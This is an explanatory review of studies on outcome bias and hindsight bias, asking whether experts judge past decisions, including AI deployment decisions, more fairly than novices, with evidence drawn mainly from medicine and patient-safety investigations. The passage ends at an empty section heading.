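# Do domain experts judge past AI safety decisions more fairly than novices?

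## What a fair judgement of a past decision is

Hospitals, airlines, space agencies and intelligence services review their own past decisions, mostly after something has gone wrong. AI companies face the same task with deployment decisions, meaning choices to release, hold back, restrict or withdraw a model. Reviewers nearly always know how the decision turned out. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that this knowledge makes a bad result seem easier to foresee than it was, and makes the decision that led to it seem worse.

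Experience in a field may not make people judge its past decisions more fairly. Experimenters have compared experts with trainees and lay people in medicine, aviation, spaceflight, intelligence analysis and a few other fields. Their results matter to anyone choosing members for an incident review board, which establishes what happened and judges the decisions behind it. Nobody seems to have compared how AI safety experts and novices judge AI decisions, so any conclusions about AI are inferred from those other fields.

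A reviewer judges a past decision fairly by asking whether it was a good one, given what the people who made it could have known at the time. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, point out that the law in many nations sets a similar standard, under which a court may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. In one of their examples, a physician finds nothing in an X-ray that looks clean to the unaided eye. A later X-ray plainly shows a tumour, the patient sues, and another doctor testifies that the physician should have seen it in the earlier image. The patient's current doctor needs the later X-ray to plan treatment, but the physician being sued did not have it when reading the first one. A review board usually has to learn from a past decision as well as judge it, and the knowledge that helps it learn makes it harder to judge fairly.

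### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is rating the same decision, made on the same information, as better or worse because of how it turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the standard demonstration and reports five experiments with 241 students in all. In the first, 20 undergraduates read fifteen short medical cases and rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case was about a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

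Every student saw both versions, spaced apart in the questionnaire, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the difference in ratings smaller. Across all matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, the failed version higher 9% of the time, and the two equally the rest of the time.

In the medical cases, the outcome might have been relevant to judging the decision. Perhaps the doctor knew something the students did not, or perhaps a death was evidence about the surgeon's skill. To address these possibilities, Baron and Hershey's later experiments used money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing further to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man who passed up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. The result of the option he did not take also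 affected the ratings. When he took the sure $200, he was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid out.

In another experiment, the students read that the physician who decides never performs the operation, so the outcome could not reflect that physician's surgical skill. The bias was smaller, at 2.9 points on the same 60-point scale, but it also affected the students' predictions of the physician's future competence.

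In the last experiment, Baron asked 111 students in his class on thinking and decision-making to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would pay each of them $20. One deck held 26 red and 26 black cards, and the mix in the other was unknown. In some versions the classmate drew from the unknown deck, then switched to the known one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but it is a mistake after a red card. So the classmate who lost was the better decision maker. Of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate keep deciding for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

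Two recent studies repeated the bypass case on a larger scale. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, recruited 692 people online, fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance, and showed each person only one version. The stated risk was always 8%, and the average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put the case to 2,058 American adults as part of a dataset for testing whether language models can imitate individual people. The average ratings were 1.66 after success and 0.88 after death, and 1.64 and 1.04 when the same people answered again about four weeks later. However, this study stated a death risk of 8% in the version where the patient lived and 2% in the version where he died. Respondents therefore rated the safer operation lower, which is a striking sign of the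 bias, but the difference in stated risk prevents a clean measure of its size. The 1.1-point gap that Aiyer and colleagues found is a better estimate.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes ought to count when judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias. In the online sample, average ratings of the outcome's importance were above 4 on a five-point scale, and only 44 people rated it below the midpoint. Much of the gap among lay people may therefore arise because they think a doctor whose patient died has, in some sense, decided badly. A review board can instruct its members to disregard the outcome. However, the 44 people who already agreed with that instruction still gave average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Agreement may therefore shrink the gap by about a third without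 closing it, though this estimate comes from a very small, self-selected group.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is overestimating, once one knows a result, how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand, whereas outcome bias concerns judgements of a decision's quality. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments. Students in Israel read a short passage about a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with facts pointing both ways, such as the Gurkhas' small numbers and their bravery. Twenty students who were not told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Another twenty, whose passage had an extra sentence reporting that the British had won, put it at 57.2%, although the question was still how probable the victory had been in the light of the passage.

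Fischhoff gave other groups different endings, most of them false, and each group rated its own ending as more likely than the uninformed students had. Readers told of a Gurkha victory gave it a probability of 38.4%, against 21.3% from those given no ending. Across six sub-experiments on two historical events and two psychotherapy cases, readers told of an outcome rated it as more likely for all 24 outcomes. Fischhoff described this as an approximate doubling of perceived likelihood. That is true of the odds, which rose by a factor of 1.96 on average, but the probability rose by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The usually quoted rise of 23.4 points for the British victory was the largest of the 24.

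The ending also changed which facts readers thought were relevant. In one group, readers who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7, while readers who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. A list of missed warning signs in an incident report has the same problem, because the reviewer who writes it already knows what happened.

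In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other people who didn't know it would. Both groups overestimated how likely that outcome would have seemed. Most were unaware that knowing it had changed their view. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the result as a form of overconfidence, in which people who see a "surprise-free past" underestimate how much they have to learn and so face a future full of surprises.

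Direct replications of the 1975 paper are few and mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replication studies, lists three. Chen and colleagues reproduced the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 failed to find the effect. These two failures are less worrying because the evidence for hindsight bias doesn't rest on this one design. Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers that dealt with the bias by 2012, on subjects from labour disputes to medical diagnosis. The effect's existence is much more certain than its size in any particular case.

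In a real review, hindsight bias and outcome bias act together. Baron and Hershey described two ways a death can lower people's rating of the decision that preceded it. Hindsight bias makes the death seem to have been likely, so the decision looks worse for having risked it. Outcome bias lowers the rating directly, even when everyone agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey's experiments held the odds fixed to isolate this direct effect.

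In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people, without telling them how likely the harm was. In one story, a strawberry farmer houses her pickers near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she expects no flood and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. Either the river stays low, or an unforeseen downpour drowns a worker and his two children. Readers of the fatal ending thought a flood had been more probable and the farmer's reasons for expecting none weaker, and they judged her more negligent and more blameworthy. The outcome affected blame through these other judgements, and once Kneer and Skoczeń accounted for perceived reasons and negligence, they found no significant direct effect. But only about a third of the outcome's effect on punishment came through judgements of probability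 and negligence. Nobes et al. (2023) found a similar split, in which people mostly reserved high punishment for those who seemed negligent and whose accident ended badly.

One weakness of this sort of analysis is that all the answers came from one questionnaire, so people may have blamed someone first and then raised the probability to match. Still, the analysis fits the 1975 findings well, and it suggests that a reviewer can honestly believe the outcome played no part in the verdict even when the outcome shaped every estimate behind it.

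### When the outcome is evidence

Ignoring outcomes altogether would also be a mistake. Baron and Hershey divide the relevant information into what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows (including the outcome), and what both know. The outcome is legitimate evidence when it helps the judge guess what only the decision maker knew. They add that outcomes are most useful as evidence when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. An AI company that supplies the only record of why it released a model would be an example.

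A small calculation shows how much an outcome can be worth. Suppose a deployment team is either careful, in which case its releases cause harm 1% of the time, or careless, in which case they cause harm 5% of the time. The reviewer has no idea which, and starts at even odds. Then a release causes harm. Bayes's rule weights each possibility by how often it would produce what happened:

P(careless, given harm) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.83

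P(careless, given no harm) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.49

So the reviewer should think much worse of the team after a harmful release, but hardly any better of it after a harmless one. Harm is five times as common with a careless team as with a careful one, while harmless releases are almost equally common with both. After a hundred harmless releases, though, the chance that the team is careless falls below 2%.

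Suppose the reviewer now reads the file, including the tests the team ran, the risks it wrote down and the objections it heard, and is 95% sure that the team was careful. Learning that harm occurred then raises the probability of carelessness from 5% to 21%, which justifies a second look at the file but is far from enough to conclude that the team was careless. If the file leaves no doubt about whether the team was careful, the outcome adds nothing. The students in Baron and Hershey's study were in roughly that position, since they had the 8% figure and were told that the physician knew no more than they did.

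By the same arithmetic, a rational reviewer who rates careful decisions 2 and careless ones −2, and who has no file, would average −1.3 after harm and about 0 after no harm. That difference is larger than the one the online sample showed in the bypass case, even though this reviewer is unbiased. So a difference in ratings in the experiments is a sign of bias only if the reviewers had the same information as the decision maker.

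The philosopher Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that psychologists have committed the "fallacy fallacy", the mistake of seeing a fallacy where there is none. A juror must estimate how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of track, given the evidence available at the time, but she may have misread that evidence. If a train did derail, her estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so she ought to raise it.

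Learning that an event happened should raise a person's estimate of how likely it was. If the values she considers possible for the true risk have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, her estimate should rise to m + s²/m. A juror who thinks 1% and 5% equally likely has an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 2 points, so she should go up to about 4.3%. By the same formula, much of the hindsight effect among Fischhoff's students could be reasonable. Each story had four possible endings, so the average ending started at 25%, and a rise of 10.8 points would be right for a reader whose uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 16 points. That much uncertainty is reasonable after reading a few lines about an obscure war. The 23.4-point rise for the British victory, which started at about 34%, would require a standard deviation of about 28 points, which is a lot.

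Hedden's defence therefore seriously weakens the evidence from the first of the 1975 experiments, taken alone. It does much less to weaken the experiments in which people had to say what others who didn't know the ending would estimate, because the right answer there is what those others did estimate, and the informed readers got it wrong. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* also replies to Hedden, arguing that the experimenters themselves often recognise these points. The two classic papers support this. Fischhoff described a judge who has seen several wars of the same kind and properly revises the odds after another one, and Baron and Hershey designed their cases so that the outcome would reveal nothing new.

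Lawyers have a similar dispute. *Hindsight Evidence* treats outcomes as a category of evidence, with a framework for deciding how much weight they deserve and whether a jury should hear of them at all. A review board should therefore give an outcome weight roughly in proportion to how much information the file is missing. Reviewers should use the outcome to ask what might be missing, but should not also count it against the people involved.

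### Gap, leniency and noise

Experts and novices could differ in three ways that are easy to confuse. The outcome gap, which measures outcome bias, is a group's average rating of a decision when it ends well minus its average rating of the same decision when it ends badly. Leniency is how mild the group's ratings are on average, whatever the outcome. Noise is disagreement between reviewers who judge the same file.

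Aiyer and colleagues asked half of their participants to judge a physician's decision to go ahead with bypass surgery, and the other half to judge the same decision made by the patient.

| Who decided | Mean after success | Mean after failure | Outcome gap | Average of the two means | Standard deviation after success | Standard deviation after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 1.55 |
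| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 1.36 |

The raters judged patients a little more leniently, and the outcome influenced those judgements less. Each person judged a single file, so the standard deviations measure noise here. They are nearly twice as large after failure, which means people broadly agreed about the operation unless it failed. If that holds for professional reviewers, the cases that reach a review board are the ones where the verdict depends most on who is on the board.

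Leniency is a misleading measure of fairness. Suppose senior engineers rate a set of releases 2.0 when they end well and 1.2 when they end badly, while new hires rate the same releases 0.2 and 0.1. Anyone under review would rather face the senior engineers, and a study of only the bad endings would find them more lenient. But the outcome changes their ratings by 0.8, eight times as much as it changes the new hires' ratings. A group with no average gap between good and bad endings can still judge poorly if its members contradict one another.

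The word "expert" also covers two kinds of people. A domain expert has long training or practice in the field where the decision was made, like a surgeon who reviews another surgeon's operation. An investigation expert has training and practice in reviewing incidents but may never have worked in the field, like an accident investigator who comes to a hospital from the railways. Knowledge of surgery might help a reviewer remember how uncertain such decisions are, or might only help them explain more convincingly why the patient was bound to die. Investigation is a different skill with its own habits, so a finding about one kind of expert does not carry over to the other. A novice is a trainee or junior member of the field, and a lay person has no training in it. The students and online volunteers in the experiments above were nearly all lay people for the decisions they judged, so a gap of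 about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale is the lay baseline for the bypass case.

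## Safety investigators, hospital staff and the public judge the same incidents

The most direct comparison of lay people, workers in a field and trained investigators comes from patient safety research. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) asked 212 people to judge the same three hospital incidents and varied how badly the patient fared. The participants were 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare workers and 41 people with expertise in patient safety. Thirty of the 41 were clinical experts who had worked in healthcare, completed at least ten investigations, trained in safety or investigation, and held a job in that area. The other 11 were non-clinical experts, such as researchers, policymakers and human factors engineers, who design work around people's abilities and limits.

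These groups only roughly fit the distinction between domain experts and investigation experts. The clinical experts were both, and the non-clinical experts had expertise in investigation from outside the clinic. The hospital staff knew the field, but the analysis did not separate them by profession, so the group may include both senior doctors and recent recruits.

### Three incidents with interchangeable endings

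Lea's doctoral thesis, *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare* (2025), reprints the study with the full cases. In one case, Samantha Giles, a 32-year-old teacher, comes to an emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a blood clot in her lungs and prescribes a blood thinner, but the nurse picks up the wrong syringe and gives her far too much. The case has three endings. In the mildest, staff watch her closely and she goes home the next day. In the second, she vomits blood from an ulcer and stays two extra days. In the third, she bleeds inside her head and dies. The other two cases are about a confused 80-year-old woman who falls because nobody fitted a sensor to warn staff, and a junior doctor who forgets to tell the next shift about a pending X-ray that will show a perforated bowel.

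Participants then read the same investigation findings, whatever the ending. In the syringe case, these included a shortage of nurses, look-alike syringes stored together, and a badly lit cupboard. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how responsible the staff were for causing the incident, how avoidable it was, and how important it was to investigate. They also chose up to five of eight recommendations. Two were punitive, and the other six ranged from weak to strong in their likely effect on safety. In the syringe case, suspending the nurse was punitive, a warning poster was weak, and buying syringes designed to prevent mix-ups was strong.

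Everyone read all three incidents, each with a different ending. Because the stories differed, nobody could repeat an earlier answer, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did. The ending gave no information about the staff, since the nurse picked up the same wrong syringe in the same badly lit room whichever ending followed. A difference in ratings between endings is therefore good evidence of bias.

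This may not be quite the same bias as in the bypass case, though. In two of the three incidents someone made a slip, whereas the bypass physician made a deliberate choice, as an AI company does when it releases a model. Responsibility is also a different measure from decision quality. In the hospital cases it could only mean blame. But when Aiyer and colleagues repeated the bypass case, people held the decision maker more responsible after success than after failure, presumably because responsibility there meant credit.

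### The experts were more lenient

On a five-point scale where higher ratings are worse for the staff, the average responsibility rating was 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm, 3.16 after severe harm and 3.25 after a death. The outcome gap, which is the rating after a death minus the rating after little or no harm, was a small 0.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.41).

The differences between groups were much larger. The public rated the responsibility of the staff involved at 3.67 on average, compared with 3.39 among hospital staff, 2.82 among clinical experts and 2.66 among non-clinical experts. The 0.85-point gap between the public and clinical experts was over three times the effect of a death.

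But each of these group figures is an average over all three endings, so it measures leniency. To find out whether experts have a smaller outcome gap, one needs each group's ratings for each ending. Lea and colleagues did not report responsibility ratings that way, and their statistical models could not have revealed a difference. In simplified form, the main model was:

rating = baseline + effect of the ending + effect of the group + adjustments for the story and the person

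The model predicts that experts rate the nurse's responsibility 0.90 lower than the public does. If a member of the public rates it at 3.50 when Giles goes home and 3.76 when she dies, the model predicts 2.60 and 2.86 for an otherwise similar expert. The gap between endings is 0.26 for both because the model gives death the same effect on everyone's ratings. Testing whether expertise shrinks the gap requires a term that lets the effect of the ending vary by group, and none of the fifteen models printed in full in the thesis has one. The separate table of differences between groups can't test this either, because it adjusts for the ending and so compares averages.

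Adding the term would probably not have settled the question. Based on a rough estimate of how much individual ratings varied, taken from the confidence interval around the 0.26, a comparison of 41 experts with 100 members of the public would estimate the difference between their outcome gaps with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, which is more than the whole gap. Even if experts had no outcome bias, a study would need roughly 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If expertise halved the gap, it would need about 1,150 in each group.

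### A death raised support for punishment in every group

Lea and colleagues broke down one measure, the number of people who chose at least one punitive recommendation, by both group and ending.

| Group | Low or no harm | Severe harm | Death | Rise from low harm to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public (100) | 25 (25.0%) | 27 (27.0%) | 34 (34.0%) | 9.0 points |
| Healthcare staff (71) | 9 (12.7%) | 9 (12.7%) | 18 (25.4%) | 12.7 points |
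| Experts (41) | 6 (14.6%) | 5 (12.2%) | 10 (24.4%) | 9.8 points |

The experts' outcome gap on this measure was about the same as the public's in absolute terms but larger in relative terms, since the share choosing punishment rose by two thirds among experts and by about a third among the public. Staff, who chose punishment slightly less often than the experts when little harm resulted, had the widest gap.

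All of these rankings are uncertain. The experts' rise of 9.8 points amounts to four people. If the answers are treated as independent, its margin of error is about 17 points either way, and the difference between the experts' gap and the public's could plausibly be 20 points in either direction. The shares are also not adjusted for which people read which story ending in death, which could matter with only 41 experts spread over nine versions of the questionnaire.

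The effect is clearer across all 212 people. Forty chose a punitive recommendation after low harm, 41 after severe harm and 62 after a death. Severe harm raised the responsibility ratings by 0.17 but barely changed punishment.

Lea and colleagues nevertheless report in their abstract that people with safety expertise showed these associations "to a lesser extent" than the others, and a summary box in the paper suggests that expertise may reduce the biases without eliminating them. Lea repeats the conclusion in the thesis. It rests on the experts' lower responsibility ratings, smaller share of punitive choices and preference for stronger recommendations. These are differences in how experts answered overall, not in how much the outcome affected their answers. Expertise may well reduce outcome bias in incident reviews, but this study doesn't show that it does. Nobody seems to have published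 a reply or a replication.

Still, if the investigation was right that short staffing and bad lighting led to the error, suspending the nurse is a poor remedy whatever happened to Giles, and the experts, who suggest it least often, are closest to the truth. A nurse facing a review would have good reason to prefer them. But she would also have good reason to worry, because whether her patient lived seems to matter to experts too. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* found this effect among experienced clinicians, with general practitioners marking trainees' reasoning lower after a bad outcome.

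The category of punitive recommendations is also fairly broad. For the forgotten X-ray, it included both suspending the junior doctor and training them to prioritise tasks. Someone who chose the training may have meant it as help.

### Investigators in other fields can be harsher than novices

Safety investigators can also be too harsh on workers. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, gave professional industrial investigators and undergraduates a summary of a workplace event, written so that the evidence pointed equally to a worker and a tyre. They asked both groups to divide the cause between factors, and both put too much of it on the worker. When MacLean and Dror combined their results with two earlier studies that used the same summary, the professionals' bias had a standardised effect size of 0.97, compared with 0.32 for the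 students. The professionals were also confident that they had been objective.

The professionals blamed the individual more than novices did in one study and less in the other. Training may explain the difference. Patient safety specialists have been told for over two decades to look for system failures behind individual mistakes, and those who answer a survey advertised on Twitter (now X), as Lea's participants did, may be especially committed to the idea. They may also have recognised what the survey was testing. The material could also explain the difference, since Lea's participants read a list of mostly organisational causes, while MacLean and Dror's read an account balanced between two causes. Both explanations could be true. An investigator's leniency probably depends on the school of investigation they come from, so a board also chooses between schools when it recruits investigators.

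MacLean and Dror did not vary how badly the event ended, so their result concerns whom people blame and does not address the outcome gap. A police study, *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, has the same limitation. It found that officers attached to the criminal investigation office rated an innocent suspect as more likely to be guilty than less specialised officers did. That finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

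Investigators do have skills that novices lack. In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael gave professionals and students biasing background information, then a witness statement that mixed possible facts with opinions. The professionals mistook fewer opinions for facts. Participants who sorted the facts from the opinions before judging the statement made fewer of these mistakes than those who sorted them afterwards. But sorting first did not change how professionals or students judged the witness's credibility or the cause of the event. Being careful with evidence and reaching an unbiased verdict seem to be partly separate abilities.

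### Former victims held staff more responsible

Sixty-three of Lea's 212 participants had been harmed in a safety incident or had a close relative who had. Those who had been victims, but had never been involved in an incident as staff, rated responsibility about half a point higher than people with no such history, which is about twice the effect of a death. They also rated investigation 0.31 points more important. Involvement as staff had no significant effect on any rating, though the estimate for responsibility was also positive and too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

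As with the experts, this is a difference in severity. Lea and colleagues did not test whether victims reacted more strongly than others to a bad ending. The half-point difference is also less certain than the effect of the ending, because the researchers assigned endings at random but could not assign histories. Harmed people who volunteer for a survey about incidents may be those with the strongest grievances. Adding incident history to the model of responsibility also made the measure of fit slightly worse, because the improvement was too small to justify the extra variables.

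The cases have no correct responsibility rating, so the ratings can't show whether victims judge less fairly. Someone who has watched a hospital explain away an injury may know something that other reviewers don't. In another study in the thesis, a panel of people with experience of investigations ranked involving patients and families highly as a mark of a good investigation. Lea argues that patients and families bring perspectives other people lack.

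Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, recruited 449 health professionals, managers and community representatives in Spain. They excluded people whose own experience of a severe adverse event might influence their answers, and left out fatal endings so that the severity of harm would not sway participants. Participants watched short animated cases and classified each unsafe act as an honest error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour. Their answers matched the researchers' own classification 48.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The researchers' classification was a consensus reached after a pilot, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a participant was wrong. Still, people would presumably not find it easier to agree about fatal cases.

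### Avoidability and the decision to investigate

A death did not make the incidents seem more avoidable. The average avoidability ratings were 4.02 after low harm and 3.98 after either severe harm or death. The public gave the highest ratings, at 4.31, followed by staff at 3.94, non-clinical experts at 3.93 and clinical experts at 3.78.

Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may explain why the ratings were high throughout, but they acknowledge that they did not test this. Their design could not test it, because every participant knew that an incident had occurred. Even in the mildest version, participants read that Giles got the wrong dose and saw a list of the reasons. Measuring hindsight bias would require a group whose account stopped before the nurse reached for the syringe. The high ratings may also be right, because picking up the wrong syringe is a very avoidable error.

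The flat ratings do help explain how the ending affected blame. In Kneer and Skoczeń's story of the flooded farm, a fatal ending increased blame largely by making the flood seem more probable. Here the participants blamed staff more for a death even though they thought the incidents no more avoidable. A reviewer who carefully reconstructs what staff could have foreseen may therefore have dealt with only part of the problem.

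Of all the judgments, the outcome most affected how important people thought it was to investigate an incident. Importance ratings averaged 4.09 after low harm, 4.48 after severe harm and 4.73 after a death. The groups differed little, with averages from 4.37 to 4.54. Lea and colleagues point out that the opportunities for learning were the same whatever the outcome. A hospital has other reasons to investigate a death, such as owing the family an explanation, so not all of the outcome's effect is bias.

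Tying investigations to harm still has drawbacks. *Closing investigations* describes how national policy in England did this, and quotes a participant whose organisation had to report on 44 pressure ulcers in a year, often with the same five or six causes. Near misses get less attention under such a rule, though investigators may learn more from them. Reviewers also see mostly bad outcomes, so nobody can observe their outcome gap in their ordinary work, and a lenient reviewer would look much the same as an unbiased one.

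Lea argues that small biases could accumulate over an investigation, because a bad outcome affects whether anyone investigates, then whom the investigator holds responsible, and then what the report recommends. This is plausible but untested, since the participants answered separate questions about cases that someone else had already investigated. The study also covered only individuals, and teams might correct their members' biases or amplify them.

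Lea's study probably differs most from real reviews in giving participants a finished list of causes, with between five and eight contributing factors for each case. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* analysed real investigations and found a median of two factors, with none identified in 23% of investigations. Factors to do with individual people, particularly the care team, made up 47% of the total, and 11% of investigations identified only such factors. In practice, a reviewer has to notice a factor such as the badly lit cupboard before giving it any weight. Trained investigators may be most useful at this step, or knowing that the patient died may do the most harm here, but a survey that lists the factors in advance can't show which.

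## Doctors reviewing other doctors' care

Lea and colleagues compared broad groups, from members of the public to safety specialists. Other researchers have asked doctors to judge care in their own specialty, where they should best understand how uncertain the decisions were.

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient was injured under anaesthesia. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case and did not know the study's purpose. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, based on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

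The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers rewrote a case's outcome from temporary to permanent injury, and rose by 28 points when they made the reverse change. If the cases that really ended in permanent injury had simply involved worse care, reviewers would have kept rating them lower after the researchers rewrote the outcome. The shift in both directions is therefore good evidence that the outcome itself changed the ratings.

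In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged care significantly more harshly when the injury was worse. The test could have missed the effect in the other six pairs, since a difference had to reach nearly 20 points to count as significant if half of the reviewers saw each version.

A fall in approval of about 30 points is enough to reverse many verdicts. If 65% of anaesthesiologists would approve of the care in a file that ends in a temporary injury, a panel of five, picked at random and voting independently, would clear the doctor by majority vote about 76% of the time. If the injury is permanent and approval drops to 34%, such a panel would clear the same doctor about 22% of the time.

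Some of this shift could be legitimate. Caplan and colleagues gave their reviewers standardised abstracts, which leave out much of what the people in the operating theatre knew. An anaesthesiologist might reasonably think that a permanent brain injury points to a longer time without oxygen than a temporary one does, and so to a slower response. A lay person would probably not draw that inference, so knowledge of the field can make an outcome more informative as well as more misleading. The study found a large outcome gap among specialists, but it had no trainees or lay people to compare them with, so it can't show whether the gap is larger or smaller than in other groups.

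### The quality of the care affects the size of the gap

Every patient in Caplan's cases came to some harm. *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (Gupta and colleagues, 2011) also included good outcomes, and a group who weren't told the outcome. It surveyed 587 emergency physicians about six cases, written to range from very good care to poor care. In all six, ratings were highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. The outcome moved the rating by about a whole category, such as from good to average, when the care was middling, and by less when the care was clearly good or clearly bad.

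Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, translated four of these cases, adapted them to Dutch guidelines and sent them to doctors in the Netherlands. The 191 participants were mostly emergency physicians, with some general practitioners. For each case, doctors read a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, chosen at random. They then rated the care, said whether it was adequate, and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

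| Case | Quality of care as written | Adequate, bad ending | Adequate, no ending | Adequate, good ending | Estimated risk, bad ending | Estimated risk, no ending | Estimated risk, good ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% | 32.4% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% | 43.5% | 32.1% | 31.5% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% | 62.2% | 49.2% | 38.2% |

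In the fourth case, a patient with a headache received excellent care, and the ending did not significantly affect the ratings. Estimates of the risk stayed between 6.6% and 8.0% whatever the ending. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors all recognised the bad outcome as rare, so they did not hold it against their colleague.

The doctors who read the cases without an ending provide a baseline. In the abdominal pain case, the bad ending accounted for nearly all of the 44-point gap, cutting approval from 84% to 44%. In the chest pain case, the good ending accounted for nearly all of the 19-point gap, raising approval from 8% to 24%. Gupta and colleagues found that good endings raised ratings more than bad endings lowered them, but the Dutch figures suggest that this depends on the baseline rating, because care that almost everyone already calls inadequate can't lose much more approval.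 Reviews that begin only after harm will therefore judge decent care too harshly. Poor care that ends well may never be reviewed, and if it is, it will look better than it was.

The same doctors' risk estimates show hindsight bias. In the abdominal pain case, the estimate was 17.5 percentage points higher when doctors were told of a bad outcome than when they were told no outcome. Some increase is reasonable by Hedden's argument, but by the formula given earlier, an increase this large from 14.9% would be right only for someone whose uncertainty about the risk had a standard deviation of about 16 points. That is larger than the estimate itself, and seems like a lot of uncertainty for doctors who often see abdominal pain.

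Plaum's doctors thought worse of the care and also thought the harm had been more likely, whereas in Lea's hospital incidents a death increased blame but did not make the incident seem more avoidable. The staff in Lea's cases had made slips that anyone could recognise, but emergency physicians have to decide how much risk to accept, which probably leaves more room for hindsight.

### Supervisors marking their trainees

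The outcome of a case can affect a reviewer's judgment even if the reviewer doesn't mention it. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, tested 62 doctors who supervise trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. Each supervisor read six cases in which a trainee settled on one of two plausible diagnoses and failed to consider or test for the other. In one, the trainee attributed a patient's breathlessness to pneumonia and prescribed antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lungs. The patient then either got better on the antibiotics or got worse because there was a clot.

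The supervisors marked the trainee's performance from 1 to 10, where 6 is the lowest pass in Dutch education. The average mark was 6.26 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one, so the ending turned an average pass into a fail. They also listed what the trainee had done well and badly, with an average of 2.35 criticisms after a bad ending and 1.80 after a good one. About 97% of their comments were about the trainee's reasoning, and hardly any were about what happened to the patient. A trainee who read the comments after a bad ending would conclude that the reasoning had been worse, although it was identical in both cases.

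The supervisors then marked each trainee again, and the marks did not change significantly, so writing out their reasons didn't correct the bias. The reasons may have been sincere, since a supervisor who knows about the clot will notice more places where the trainee could have thought of it.

The higher mark may not have been the fair one. The trainee failed to consider a dangerous alternative in both versions, so a pass after the patient recovered may be too generous. No group judged the case without being told the outcome, so the experiment can't show which mark was further off. A small part of the difference may also be reasonable, because a trainee who was right about an ambiguous case might have noticed something at the bedside that the written case left out.

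These supervisors had practised for an average of 19.5 years, and none for less than four. The centre where they work also trains them in giving feedback. Of the 63 supervisors approached at a seminar, 62 agreed to take part, so an unusual set of volunteers can't explain the result. This study also had no novices for comparison, but a substantial gap remained despite the supervisors' experience and training.

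Doctors with a special interest in diagnostic error are also influenced by how a case ends. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, gave members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine eight ambiguous cases and asked which cognitive biases had affected the doctor in each. The members reported twice as many biases when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong. They are probably the closest thing to investigation experts in these medical studies, and their knowledge of bias gave them more faults to find in a colleague once they knew the patient had suffered.

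### Whether seniority narrows the gap

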